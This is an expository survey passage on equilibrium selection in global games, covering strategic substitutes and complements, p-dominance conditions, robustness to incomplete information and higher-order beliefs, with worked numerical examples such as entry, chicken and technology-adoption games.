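Deletion stops early because the firms can hold inconsistent expectations. Firm 1 may expect firms 2 and 3 both to enter, while firm 2 enters because it expects firm 3 to stay out. In an equilibrium, each firm is right about the others' strategies. Suppose that, in some equilibrium, firm 1 left the market near a certain θ and both rivals entered. The probabilities that firms 2 and 3 assign to each other's entry, each at its own cutoff, would then add up to 1. The three conditions would give θ = c + δ₂ + δ₃, which is 1.3 in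 the example, but firm 2 has already entered alongside firm 1 at 1.1. So this switch can't happen at any lower θ, even though deletion can't rule it out above 0.3.

If the firms have played in similar markets before and have learned what to expect of each other, an analyst can therefore rely on the theorem, and the ordered equilibrium is a reasonable prediction even when their costs differ only slightly. If they are meeting for the first time and can only reason about each other, the deletion argument applies, and a small cost difference is enough to support that prediction with two firms but not with three.

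### Does the known order do the selecting?

Under complements, private signals select an equilibrium even when all players are identical. Under substitutes, the players' payoffs must also differ, so the selection might be due entirely to the known order of the players. Even without a theory of private signals, an outsider could have guessed that the firm with the lowest cost would enter first.

Yet the order alone does not rule out the other equilibria. When θ is common knowledge, the firm with the extra cost can still take the market if its rival expects it to. A different kind of private information does not necessarily ensure a unique equilibrium either. Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang (2023), in *Equilibrium uniqueness in entry games with private information*, rank firms by "strength", a measure of how well each can endure competition. They show that a "herculean" equilibrium, in which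 entry follows this ranking, always exists in the settings that applied work usually considers, but they need further conditions to show that it is the only equilibrium.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each firm privately knows what it would earn alone, and the two amounts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean is 0.55 for firm 1 and 0.45 for firm 2, and each loses 1 if both enter. In one equilibrium, firm 1 enters 99.7% of the time and firm 2 0.3%. In another, firm 2 enters 98.5% of the time and firm 1 only 1.5%. Both firms know that firm 1 is stronger on average, but a firm's own earnings reveal nothing about its rival's, so there is no contagion from one signal to the next. (If the standard deviation were above about 0.4, there would be one equilibrium, even between firms with the same mean.)

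In the global game, the order determines which equilibrium survives, and the correlated signals eliminate the rest. Harrison argues that the assumption replaces a stronger one. Earlier selection results had assumed perfect symmetry in the dominance regions, and firms with exactly equal costs must be rare. Harrison and Jara-Moroni point to applications in industrial organisation, collective action and finance, where differences between players are often easy to see.

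That defence shows convincingly that differences exist, but is less convincing about what players know of them. Suppose firm 2 is equally likely to have a cost disadvantage or a cost advantage of 0.1, and neither firm has any information about which. If the firms care only about average profit, they behave as if their costs were equal, and both assignments survive however accurately the firms observe θ.

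Two firms, however, need only enough information to tell which is stronger, not full common knowledge of the order. If they observe both θ and δ with small errors, the 1993 theorem still applies, because raising θ while holding δ fixed leads to states where the stronger firm enters whatever its rival does.

In Hoffmann and Sabarwal's version of chicken, the order itself depends on the state. Both countries know how hostile country 2 is, but they observe country 1's hostility with a small error. When country 1 is more hostile than country 2, it attacks and country 2 backs down. This game is not covered by Harrison and Jara-Moroni's theorem because it has only one dominance region, for country 1 at high levels of hostility. When country 1 is less hostile than country 2, risk dominance favours the opposite outcome. But if country 1 always has some desire to attack an opponent who backs down,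 there is no dominance region at low levels of hostility, so deletion cannot start there.

More players make it harder to know the order. If ten firms have costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, neighbours in the ranking differ by 0.022. With c = 1, two neighbours can swap places in equilibrium unless σ is below about 0.005, compared with 0.028 for two firms with costs of 0 and 0.1. To rule out such swaps, the errors must shrink as the gaps do, and in the limit of a large population of identical players there is no order.

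## Populations that mix complements and substitutes, 2012 to 2019

Some markets contain both players who prefer that fewer others make the same choice, like the firms in the entry game, and players who prefer that more do, like the investors in the investment game. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) gives the example of an industry where some firms compete on price, which makes their choices complements, and others on quantity, which makes them substitutes. According to *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026), relatively few studies deal with such mixtures, and those that do are often limited to special classes such as public goods games and global games.

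The smallest mixed game is matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to differ. It has no equilibrium without randomisation. Reversing the labels of one player's actions leaves the game mixed because, by a lemma of Neary's, it reverses the effect each player has on the other, so the player who wanted to match now wants to differ and vice versa. A mixed game with two players and two actions has only one equilibrium, except when payoffs tie, so private signals are not needed to select one.

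With three players, a game that mixes strategic complements and substitutes can have more than one strict equilibrium. Suppose two shops and a supermarket each decide whether to open in a new district. A shop that opens earns x − 1, plus 0.9 if the other shop opens and 0.1 if the supermarket does. The supermarket earns 2 if it opens alone, but loses 1 if one shop also opens and 5 if both do. Any business that stays away earns 0. The shops have strategic complements and the supermarket has strategic substitutes. When x is between 0.1 and 0.9, the game has two strict equilibria. Either both shops open and the supermarket stays away, or the supermarket opens alone.

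### A condition on how much assurance players need

*Global games with strategic complements and substitutes* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2019) proves a theorem that covers this game. Its first draft dates from 2012, and *Global Games Selection in Games with Strategic Substitutes or Complements* (Hoffmann, 2014) uses the same main condition.

Their games have finitely many players, each with finitely many ranked actions. Payoffs vary continuously with the state. Each player observes the state with an error of at most ε, drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution. At any state, a player must have either complements or substitutes, but can switch from one to the other as the state changes. For example, a shop might benefit from neighbours in a quiet district, where they attract visitors, but be hurt by them in a busy one.

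The theorem applies to one profile of actions at a time, such as "both shops open and the supermarket stays away". It uses p-dominance, which Morris, Rob and Shin introduced in 1995. Suppose a player thinks that all the others will play their parts in the profile with probability at least p, and might do anything otherwise. The player's p-dominance level is the lowest p at which playing their own part is sure to be best. A player whose part is strictly dominant needs no assurance about the others, so their level is 0. In a two-player, two-action game, the level is the indifference probability pᵢ from the 1993 theorem.

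The profile also needs a dominance region. This region consists of all states below some point, or all states above some point, where the profile assigns a strictly dominant action to every player except possibly one.

Write pᵢ(x) for player i's level at state x, and take an open interval of states that overlaps the dominance region. The theorem requires one of two conditions to hold throughout the interval:

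- With two players, p₁(x) + p₂(x) < 1.
- With I players, where I is greater than 2, pᵢ(x) < 1/I for every player i.

Then, for each x in the interval, if the errors are small enough, every strategy that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies prescribes the profile's action at signal x.

In the example's profile where both shops open, a shop gains x − 0.1 by opening if the other two players do their parts. At worst, neither of the other two opens and the shop gets x − 1. Its level is therefore (1 − x)/0.9, which is below 1/3 when x is above 0.7. The supermarket should stay away if the probability that both shops open is at least 2/7, or about 0.29, so its level is below 1/3 at every state. When x is above 1, opening is dominant for both shops, and the supermarket is the one player who doesn't need a dominant action.

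The theorem thus selects this profile at every x above 0.7 but makes no prediction between 0.1 and 0.7. The supermarket's solo entry never meets the condition, because the supermarket would have to be at least 5/7 sure that both shops were staying out.

### Where the 1/I comes from

Suppose deletion has settled play at low signals, and consider a player at the edge of the settled region. Under a flat prior, this player has the uniform belief described earlier, so the number of other players with lower signals is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to I − 1. The probability that all the others have lower signals is therefore 1/I.

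Hoffmann and Sabarwal get the same number by integrating over uniform errors. The result depends on the players' signals being equally accurate. If one of three players saw the state almost exactly and the others did not, that player would assign a probability of only 1/4 to both of the others having lower signals.

The theorem uses only the case where all the others have lower signals, and assumes they take the least favorable actions in every other case. This makes it possible to ignore whether the others' actions are complements or substitutes, but it discards most of the information in the uniform belief.

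### The proof

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the dominance region lies at low states. Every player except one plays the profile there because it is dominant. If the remaining player's signal is well inside the region, that player is certain that the others are playing the profile and so plays it too.

Suppose the theorem is false at some state x̂ in the interval. Then, however small the errors are, some player could still choose another action at x̂ after all rounds of deletion. Each player has an unbroken run of settled signals going up from the dominance region. Let Ann be the player whose run ends first, and call the point where it ends her edge. Ann's edge can't be above x̂.

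At her edge, Ann assigns a probability of at least about 1/I to all the others having lower signals than hers. In that case they would all play the profile, because their settled regions extend at least as far as hers. If Ann's level were below this probability, playing her own part would be strictly best, and deletion would have continued past her edge. So her level there must be at least about 1/I.

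This holds for ever smaller errors. As ε goes to zero, a sequence of such edges converges to a state in the interval. By continuity, some player has a level of at least 1/I at that state, which contradicts the condition. (Levels can jump upwards at a limit but not downwards, and the argument needs only this.)

With two players, the proof uses both edges. The edges can't be more than 2ε apart, because two signals never differ by more than that, and the player with the lower edge would otherwise be certain that the other was playing the profile. As ε shrinks, both edges therefore converge to the same state. By Carlsson and van Damme's relation between beliefs, the probabilities that the two players assign to each other being in the settled region sum to about 1. Their levels must then sum to at least 1 at the limit, which again contradicts the condition. With more players there is no such relation,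 so the theorem requires each level to be low separately.

Whether a player has complements or substitutes matters at only one step. After each round of deletion, Hoffmann and Sabarwal check the player's incentives against the lowest and highest strategies that the others might still use. Checking these two extremes is enough because a player with complements has the strongest reason to choose a higher action when the others choose high actions, and a player with substitutes has the strongest reason when the others choose low actions.

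The argument seems to work without this step. A player's level already allows for anything the others might do when they do not play the profile, so a player who is sure enough that the others will play it does not need to know which deviation is worst. This would explain why the theorem can mix the two kinds of player so freely.

### Deterrence and a choice of technology

Hoffmann and Sabarwal illustrate the two-player condition with the game of chicken described earlier. If one country attacks and the other backs down, the attacker gets h, its taste for aggression, and the other gets −d. If both attack, each gets its own h minus c. If both back down, each gets 0. Country 2's taste, h₂, is known and lies between 0 and c − d. Country 1's taste is the uncertain state x.

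Consider the profile in which country 1 attacks and country 2 backs down. If country 2 backs down with probability p, country 1 gains

x − (1 − p)(c − d)

by attacking, so its level is 1 − x/(c − d), or 0 when x is above c − d. Country 2 gains h₂ − p(c − d) by attacking an opponent who attacks with probability p, so its level is h₂/(c − d). The two levels sum to less than 1 exactly when x is above h₂.

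Country 2 has no dominant action at any state. It gives way when x is between h₂ and c − d only because country 1 would certainly attack if x were above c − d.

Their other example is a game of complements, based on a model by Keser, Suleymanova and Wey. Three players choose between an inferior technology A and a superior technology B. A is worth 1 to a user, plus 1 for each other player who uses it. B is worth x, plus 3 for each other player who uses it. Since B is superior, x is above 1. If x is between 1 and 3, everyone using A and everyone using B are both strict equilibria. If x is above 3, B is dominant.

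For a player considering B, the worst case is that both of the others choose A. B is then worth x and A is worth 3. If both of the others choose B, B is worth x + 6 and A is worth 1. When the others both choose B with probability p, and otherwise both choose A, the expected gain from choosing B is

p(x + 5) + (1 − p)(x − 3) = x − 3 + 8p.

The level is therefore (3 − x)/8, which is below 1/4, and so below 1/3, when x is above 1. The theorem selects the better technology at every x between 1 and 3, even when B on its own is barely better than A.

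### What the theorem gives up

Frankel and colleagues' theorem for complements covers neither example. It requires dominance regions at both ends, but in the technology game no state makes A dominant. It also requires each player's gain from a higher action to rise with the state, but country 2's payoffs in the game of chicken do not depend on the state. Hoffmann and Sabarwal's theorem needs neither assumption. Unlike Harrison's theorem for substitutes, it also lets payoffs depend on who acts as well as on how many do. They add that using a single dominance region may avoid a critique of global games that assumes a richer set of states.

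In return, the theorem makes predictions only where the levels are low enough, and this becomes harder as players are added. With I players in the technology game, the level is (I − x)/(4(I − 1)), which is below 1/I only when

x > I − 4(I − 1)/I.

| Players | Two strict equilibria for x between | Theorem selects B for x above | Share of this range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 100% |
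| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 and 10 | 6.4 | 40% |
| 20 | 1 and 20 | 16.2 | 20% |

The predictions disappear because of the method of proof, since private signals still select B in all these games. A player whose signal is at a common cutoff considers every possible number of other players choosing B equally likely. The average gain from choosing B is then x + I − 2, which is positive whenever x is above 1. Repeated deletion therefore leaves only B throughout the range, with any number of players.

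Even so, no theorem based on levels alone could replace 1/I with a larger number. In the earlier stag hunt with I hunters, suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and leaving is worth x. A hunter's level for staying is x, so the theorem selects the stag hunt when x is below 1/I. This bound is exact because a hunter at the cutoff assigns probability 1/I to all the others staying.

The level for leaving is 1 − x, so the theorem applies to leaving only when x is above 1 − 1/I. With ten hunters, deletion selects leaving whenever x is above 0.1, but the theorem proves this only for x above 0.9.

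Under substitutes, the theorem can fail to select any profile. In the earlier entry game, three firms have costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and lose 1 for each rival that enters. For the profile in which firm 1 enters alone, firm 1's level is 1 − θ/2, which is below 1/3 only when θ is above 1.33. Firm 2's level for staying out is θ − 0.1, which is below 1/3 only when θ is below 0.43. No state satisfies both conditions, yet a direct calculation using each firm's beliefs about each rival showed that deletion leads to this profile for θ up to 0.3.

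### Treating the other players as one

Hoffmann and Sabarwal propose relaxing the condition by assuming that each player sorts the others into groups and believes that everyone in a group receives the same signal. Different players can use different groupings, but each player is alone in their own group. If player i has G(i) groups, including their own, and some player has more than two, the condition becomes pᵢ(x) < 1/G(i). If every player puts all the others in one group, making two groups in total, it is enough that the levels of any two players sum to less than 1, however many players there are.

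Their example has two domestic firms that may enter a market and a foreign firm that may leave it. The government pays a subsidy s to each domestic firm that enters, which then earns a total of s + 3 if it is alone in the market, s + 2 with one rival and s − 3 with two. The foreign firm gets no subsidy, so it earns 3, 2 or −3 in the same cases. For s between 0 and 3, there are three equilibria, each with a different pair of firms in the market.

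In one equilibrium, both domestic firms enter and the foreign firm leaves. Each domestic firm's level is (3 − s)/5, and the foreign firm's is 1/2 at every s. Since 1/2 is above 1/3, the original theorem does not apply. If each firm thinks its two rivals share a signal, every pair of levels sums to less than 1 when s is above 0.5, so the revised theorem selects this equilibrium.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal justify these beliefs with research on stereotyping, which suggests that people simplify when they have many others to keep track of. They cite work by Healy on repeated labour markets, in which firms see workers as more alike than they are. This may fairly describe how people think about a crowd, but with three or more players the beliefs can't all be correct. If the foreign firm is right that the two domestic firms share a signal, each domestic firm is wrong to think that its signal differs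 from the other's. Deletion also requires each player to predict how the others reason from their mistaken beliefs, while keeping its own.

The mistake can change the outcome. With ten hunters, correct beliefs lead everyone to leave the stag hunt when x is 0.4. If each hunter instead thinks the other nine share a signal, they all stay at any x below 0.5, and the hunt succeeds. Experience might not correct this belief. When errors are small, the hunters almost always act together, as they expect, and they would discover that their signals differed only when those signals were close to 0.5.

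Hoffmann and Sabarwal also suggest that some groups might really share a signal, which is a better defence of the market example. Suppose the domestic firms know that they share a signal, perhaps from the same trade association. Entering is least attractive to a domestic firm when the other one enters too, so in the worst case each assumes the other will enter. Each then enters if it puts the probability that the foreign firm will leave at (3 − s)/5 or more. The foreign firm leaves if it puts the probability that both will enter at 1/2 or more. Deletion again selects this equilibrium for any s above 0.5, and nobody holds a false belief.

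Most of this result also holds with separate signals. If all three firms have independent, uniformly distributed errors, a direct calculation shows that deletion selects the equilibrium when s is above about 1.04. The original theorem does not establish this because its 1/I condition is too strict for this game. Working out the firms' actual beliefs would therefore be a more convincing remedy than assuming false ones.

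### Later work

Using the theorem requires finding each player's level, which could mean checking a continuum of beliefs. Barthel, Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2021), in *A unified approach to p-dominance and its generalizations*, reduce this to two beliefs per player. Both beliefs put probability p on the others playing the profile. One puts the remaining probability on all of them choosing their lowest actions, and the other puts it on all of them choosing their highest. Checking these two beliefs is enough for complements, substitutes and mixtures of the two, because the extremes give the strongest reasons to deviate. Barthel, Hoffmann and Sabarwal represent the two beliefs as two copies of each player in a larger game, where an ordinary search for Nash equilibria finds the p-dominant profiles. The published version is Barthel, Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2022), *Characterizing robust solutions in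 monotone games*.

Their opening example is a two-player game of complements with three actions. The table gives a player's payoffs, which are the same for both.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The players are in equilibrium if both choose A, both choose B or both choose C. At p = 1/2, A fails the test that puts the remaining probability on C, because A then yields 3 on average and B yields 6. C fails when the remaining probability is on A, for the same reason. Only B passes both tests, even though both players would be better off if both chose C. B's level is 1/3 for each player, so the levels sum to 2/3, well within the two-player condition.

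Many games have no p-dominant profile when p is low, which is a serious limitation when the theorem requires levels below 1/I. Barthel and colleagues therefore also look for small sets of actions, one for each player, that contain all of a player's best replies whenever that player thinks, with probability at least p, that the others will stay within their sets. Such sets always exist, but they may contain several actions. Under complements, the smallest sets always include a lowest and a highest, as equilibria do, but those in between need not be ranked against each other. If at least two players have strict substitutes, or one has strict substitutes and another strict complements, no two of the smallest sets can be ranked.

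Lee and Oh (2021), in *Public information and global games with strategic complements and substitutes*, study public information in protest games that combine both kinds of incentive. Most recent general results still assume complements. *Large Games with Heterogeneous Players* (2020) characterises the equilibrium that private signals select in large populations of players who differ from one another, but only for complements.

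Veiel's *Essays on Information Economics* studies two-player games of complements with many actions. Veiel finds that there is no unique limit exactly when the game has a certain kind of better-response cycle, in which the players take turns switching to a better action and eventually return to where they started. Contagion can then follow the cycle instead of settling. Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, builds on this finding by proving that these cycles can't occur if each player's payoff is the product of a value for their own action and a factor that depends on the other player's action.

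Golden also shows that, under complements, a cycle needs at least six steps and three actions for each player, whereas matching pennies has a four-step cycle with only two actions each. The player who wants to differ switches, the other follows, and two more switches bring them back to the start. Extending Veiel's condition to mixed populations would therefore require handling cycles even in the smallest games.

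## Whether the selected equilibrium depends on the form of the private information

The 1993 theorem shows that in games with two players and two actions each, small errors in the private signals leave only one outcome, and that outcome is the same for every distribution of the errors. Morris and Shin point out that these are separate results, and that in larger games the first can hold without the second. Frankel and colleagues proved that under strategic complements only one outcome remains as the errors shrink to zero. They also found a game with two players and four actions each in which the distribution of the errors determines which outcome remains.

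### One game, different errors

The selected equilibrium can depend on the form of the private information even with three players and two actions, as Hans Carlsson showed in 1989. Suppose three firms each decide whether to adopt a new technical standard. Firm 1 buys from firm 2, firm 2 from firm 3, and firm 3 from firm 1. A firm that adopts gets θ minus its cost, plus 1 if its supplier adopts too. The cost is 1 for firms 1 and 2, and 1.6 for firm 3. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0.6 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which all three adopt and another in which none does.

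Suppose now that the firms observe θ with very small, normally distributed errors. The table shows how the cutoff depends on which firm has the least accurate signal.

| Accuracy of the signals | All firms adopt when θ is above |
|---|---|
| All three equally accurate | 0.72 |
| Firm 1's errors ten times as large as the others' | 0.78 |
| Firm 2's errors ten times as large | 0.60 |
| Firm 3's errors ten times as large | 0.78 |

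At θ = 0.7, all the firms adopt if firm 2 has the poor signal, and none adopts in the other three cases. Firm 3 has to be 90% sure that firm 1 will adopt, while firms 1 and 2 need to be only 30% sure of their suppliers. Firm 3's cutoff must therefore be well above firm 1's, relative to the errors in these two firms' signals. When firm 2 has the poor signal, firms 1 and 3 have accurate ones, so a small gap between their cutoffs is enough. Firm 2's errors are so large that this gap hardly affects how likely firms 1 and 2 think their suppliers are to adopt. If firm 1 or firm 3 has the poor signal, the gap must be much larger, and either firm 1 or firm 2 then thinks its supplier is too unlikely to adopt.

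The firms' choices depend on three probabilities, but three cutoffs have only two independent gaps between them. Once these gaps fix two of the probabilities, the distribution of the errors determines the third. With two players and two actions, there is one gap and one probability, so a different distribution changes the gap but not the beliefs. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2009) uses this idea to prove that the distribution never affects which equilibrium is selected in a two-player game of complements if one player has only two actions, however many the other has.

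They also list the other cases in which the size of a game of complements settles the question:

| Players | Two actions each | Three actions each | Four actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with the same payoffs | Never matters | Never matters | Can matter |
| Three or more, with the same payoffs | Never matters | Can matter | Can matter |
| Two, with different payoffs | Never matters | Can matter | Can matter |
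| Three or more, with different payoffs | Can matter | Can matter | Can matter |

The bottom row includes an economically important case, a model of currency attacks by Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin. In the model, one large trader faces many small traders, and the selected equilibrium depends on whether the large trader is better or worse informed than the small traders.

When players have the same payoffs and two actions, the distribution of the noise in their signals does not affect the selected equilibrium, even if it changes their beliefs. In Morris and Shin's three-player game, let acting yield θ if both others act, θ − 0.2 if one does, and θ − 1 if neither does. With equally accurate signals, a player at the cutoff considers all three cases equally likely, so the cutoff is 0.4. Now suppose players 1 and 2 observe θ much more accurately than player 3. At their cutoffs, players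 1 and 2 give probability 20% to both others acting, 50% to one and 30% to neither, while player 3 gives 60% to both and 40% to neither. All three still break even at 0.4, because with equal payoffs the cutoff depends only on the players' average beliefs, which still give each case probability one third.

### Finding the selected equilibrium in larger games

Basteck and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of errors, the selection at a state depends only on the payoffs at that state. Being close to the lower dominance region therefore does not tip a game towards the lower action. The modeller's choice of which economic variable to treat as uncertain does not affect the selection either, as long as actions are complements and a higher state favours higher actions.

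One method for games with many actions is to split the game into smaller ones. Suppose a sequence of steps leads from the lowest action up to some action, and private signals select the higher option in the game restricted to each step. Suppose another sequence leads down to the same action from the highest one, and private signals select the lower option at each step. Private signals then select that action in the full game. If the distribution of errors does not affect which option is selected in any of the smaller games, it does not affect the selection in the full game either.

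In their example, three lenders can each keep 1 unit of cash or lend it to a firm without security. An unsecured loan repays 0, 2/3 or 2 if neither, one or both of the others lend. The average is 8/9, which is less than 1, so nobody lends. Suppose the firm also offers secured loans, which repay something if the project fails but less than an unsecured loan if it succeeds. When the others either keep their cash or make secured loans, a secured loan repays 10/9 on average, so lenders prefer it to cash. When the others make secured or unsecured loans, an unsecured loan repays 14/9 on average and a secured one 13/9. Offering secured loans therefore leads all three lenders to make unsecured ones.

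### Equilibria that survive any small doubt

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a more demanding test in 1997. It covers every game with private information whose payoffs are almost certain to be those of the original game. An equilibrium of the original game is robust to incomplete information if each of these games has an equilibrium in which the players almost always choose the original equilibrium's actions. Morris and Shin explain that if an equilibrium is robust at some state, it remains an equilibrium near that state whatever the distribution of small errors. If noise leaves only one outcome there, that outcome must be the robust equilibrium.

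Some games have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris constructed a game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict but not robust. But they also proved that an equilibrium is robust if the players' p-dominance levels sum to at most 1. In the investment game at θ = 0.4, each player's level for not investing is 0.4, so the sum is 0.8 and not investing is robust. Hoffmann and Sabarwal showed that with more than two players, if every level is below 1/I, deletion leaves no other outcome. This is a stronger result than robustness, under a stricter condition.

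Takashi Ui found another condition, which guarantees a slightly weaker version of robustness. Some games have a potential, a function that assigns a number to each combination of actions so that, when one player switches actions, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The combination with the highest potential is robust in this weaker sense.

Neither condition requires complements. An example with substitutes is the entry game in which each firm loses 1 for every rival that enters, and firms 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Its potential is the sum of θ minus cost over all entrants, less 1 for every pair of entrants. At θ = 0.5, the potential is 0.5 if firm 1 enters alone, 0.4 if firm 2 does, 0.3 if firm 3 does, and zero or less otherwise. At almost every θ, the equilibrium in which firms enter in order of cost has the highest potential, and Harrison's theorem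 selects the same equilibrium. Small errors therefore cannot eliminate it, whatever their distribution. If the firms have identical costs, several combinations tie for the highest potential and the condition selects none of them.

A robust equilibrium need not be the only one. Without strategic complements, the distribution of errors can even determine whether a threshold equilibrium exists, as in the bank run with clustered errors.

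### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

Players in a global game face one kind of uncertainty, which comes from errors in observing θ. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, considered all small changes in players' beliefs. They describe a player by a list of beliefs, first about θ, then about the other players' beliefs about θ, and so on. Two lists are close if they nearly agree on the first k levels for some large k. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of actions that are not a best reply to any remaining belief.

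The theorem assumes richness, meaning that every action of every player is strictly dominant in some possible state. Suppose an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many states and lists of beliefs. Then arbitrarily close to the player's list of beliefs there is another for which that action is the only rationalizable one, and it remains the only one after any sufficiently small further change in beliefs.

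Two versions of Rubinstein's electronic mail game illustrate this. Both use the investment game with θ = 0.4. In the first, the players initially think that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 learns which. If it is 0.4, the players begin exchanging messages, and each message has a one-half chance of being lost. After many messages, both players know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. But each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is one step behind. Player 1 does not invest if θ is −0.4, and by Rubinstein's argument neither player invests when θ is 0.4, however many messages get through.

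The second version replaces −0.4 with 1.2. The player who learns that θ is 1.2 now invests whatever the other does. A player one step further along is at least two-thirds sure that the other invests, and so expects to gain at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, by investing. Everyone therefore invests. After many messages, the players' beliefs in both versions are close to common knowledge that θ = 0.4, but players invest only in the second version.

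The general proof builds similar chains. It starts with an imaginary player for each action, for whom that action is dominant. If some belief about the opponent's choices makes an action the only best reply, the next imaginary player holds that belief and expects each of the opponent's actions to come from a player for whom it is dominant. Repeating this k times makes the chosen action the only one left without changing the first k levels of beliefs.

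None of this requires strategic complements. In the entry game with c = 1 and θ = 0.5, suppose both firms know θ and know that the other knows it, but each thinks the other mistakenly expects its rival to believe that θ is 2. Each firm then thinks the other expects it to enter and will stay out as a result, so both enter. Small changes in higher-order beliefs can therefore select an outcome that is not an equilibrium when θ is common knowledge.

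Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem supports part of the case for global games by showing that beliefs which leave several rationalizable actions are exceptional, because some small change to them always leaves only one. But it weakens the argument that we should trust an equilibrium because it survives a little private information. Someone who knows only the first few levels of the players' beliefs can't tell which action remains. Only predictions that hold for every rationalizable strategy are safe from such changes, and at θ = 0.4 these don't determine whether anyone invests.

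### How far the objection reaches

One reply concerns what counts as a small change. In the second version of the mail game, θ has a one-half chance of being 1.2 before anyone learns anything. Kajii and Morris count a model as close to the original only if the original payoffs are almost certain from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, by that standard, no nearby model makes investing the only option at θ = 0.4. Weinstein and Yildiz think Kajii and Morris's standard suits situations in which players draw signals from a distribution everyone knows, while their own suits situations in which players simply have beliefs and a researcher knows only part of them. A market where firms repeatedly receive similar reports seems closer to the first situation, and a sudden crisis closer to the second.

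Another reply is to drop richness. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, starts from the actions that are dominant in some possible state. He then repeatedly adds every action that is the only best reply to some belief about θ and the actions already in the set. His result, as corrected in a later *Erratum*, is that the theorem still holds for a rationalizable action in the final set if the player can justify it by expecting the others to choose actions from their own final sets that they can justify in the same way.

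A dominance region at only one end can therefore protect a prediction in the investment game, but the entry game works differently. If θ in the investment game can fall below 0 but never reaches 1, not investing is the only action that is ever dominant. It is also the only best reply to itself, so Penta's procedure never reaches investing. If θ in the entry game can exceed c but never falls below 0, entering is sometimes dominant, and staying out is the best reply to entry when θ is below c. The procedure therefore reaches both actions, and the original objection applies in full.

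Strategic substitutes do not always have this effect. In Hoffmann and Sabarwal's version of chicken, only country 1 ever has a dominant action, which is to attack. Country 2's best reply is to back down, and country 1's best reply to that is to attack, so the procedure reaches only these two actions.

In Penta's example, two people each propose a quantity of a public good, choosing 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The authorities provide the average, and both people want it to equal θ. The more one person proposes, the less the other should, so the proposals are substitutes. Only 0 and 1 are ever dominant, but Penta's procedure reaches all five proposals. Even if both people know that θ is 1/2, beliefs arbitrarily close to common knowledge of this can make any of the five the only rationalizable proposal.

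Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, give a stability condition under which the effect of beliefs above level k shrinks exponentially as k rises. For example, suppose each of two firms cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from its rival. Each further level of "what the other expects" then halves the effect of a mistaken belief. Games that meet this condition already have only one equilibrium, so the condition does not help where selection is needed.

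### Beliefs about rank

Players can become unsure about each other in ways other than through small errors in observing θ. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) ask which features of the players' beliefs produce a unique outcome. They focus on rank beliefs, the probabilities a player assigns to having the highest signal, the second highest, and so on.

In their game, investing costs p and returns 1 if at least a share q of the players invest, except in the dominance regions. They prove that the outcome is unique if a higher signal never makes a player expect to rank higher among the players. They compare this to a student who gets a high test score and infers that the test was easy and others did even better. If players consider every rank equally likely, a player at the cutoff expects enough investment with probability 1 − q, so players invest when p is below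 1 − q. Neither condition is stated in terms of the precision of the signals or the shape of their errors.

In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) extend the idea to coordination games with general beliefs. They show that a single rationalizable action remains whenever players are nearly certain of each other's rank beliefs, nearly certain that everyone is nearly certain, and so on. They argue that this condition explains the selection results for global games.

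Stable rank beliefs are enough for a unique outcome, but the usual selection also requires them to be close to uniform. Suppose each player in the two-player investment game always thinks, with probability r, that their own signal is the higher one. A player at a common cutoff expects the other to invest with probability 1 − r, so the cutoff is r. Setting r = 1/2 gives the usual cutoff of 1/2. If both players are 70% sure of having the higher signal, there is still one outcome, but they invest only when their signals are above 0.7. They can't both be right, but people may be overconfident in this way. Izmalkov and Yildiz have studied coordination among players who differ in optimism.

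The two mail games depend on uneven beliefs of this kind. Because half of all messages get lost, players think there is a two-thirds chance that the other is a step behind. If only a tenth got lost, players who know that θ is 0.4 would put this chance at 53%. Investing is worthwhile for them only if the other invests with probability at least 60%, so the second version would no longer force them to invest. The first version would still rule out investing. When players are almost equally unsure whether they are ahead or behind, only the risk-dominant action can spread.

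This is a better defence of global games than an appeal to realistic signals, because it identifies the assumption that produces the result. But the assumption may be false, since people can learn something about their rank from, for example, public news and market prices. The results also cover only coordination games. In the large-population entry game, uniform rank beliefs at the cutoff are compatible with having no threshold equilibrium.

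### Signals about what others have seen

Players may also learn directly about each other's information. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018) give the example of a general who sees the messenger safely cross the first valley and concludes that the message will probably arrive.

In this version of the mail game, each player knows their own message count and also receives a private report of the other's. The report is correct with probability 1 − ψ and one too high otherwise. The equilibrium in which nobody switches to the new action still exists, but if ψ is small enough, other equilibria exist in which both players switch after enough messages. In some of these, player 1 relies mainly on their own count, while player 2 relies mainly on the report of player 1's count. Each choice supports the other, because player 1's count then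 indicates what player 2 will do, and the report of that count indicates what player 1 will do.

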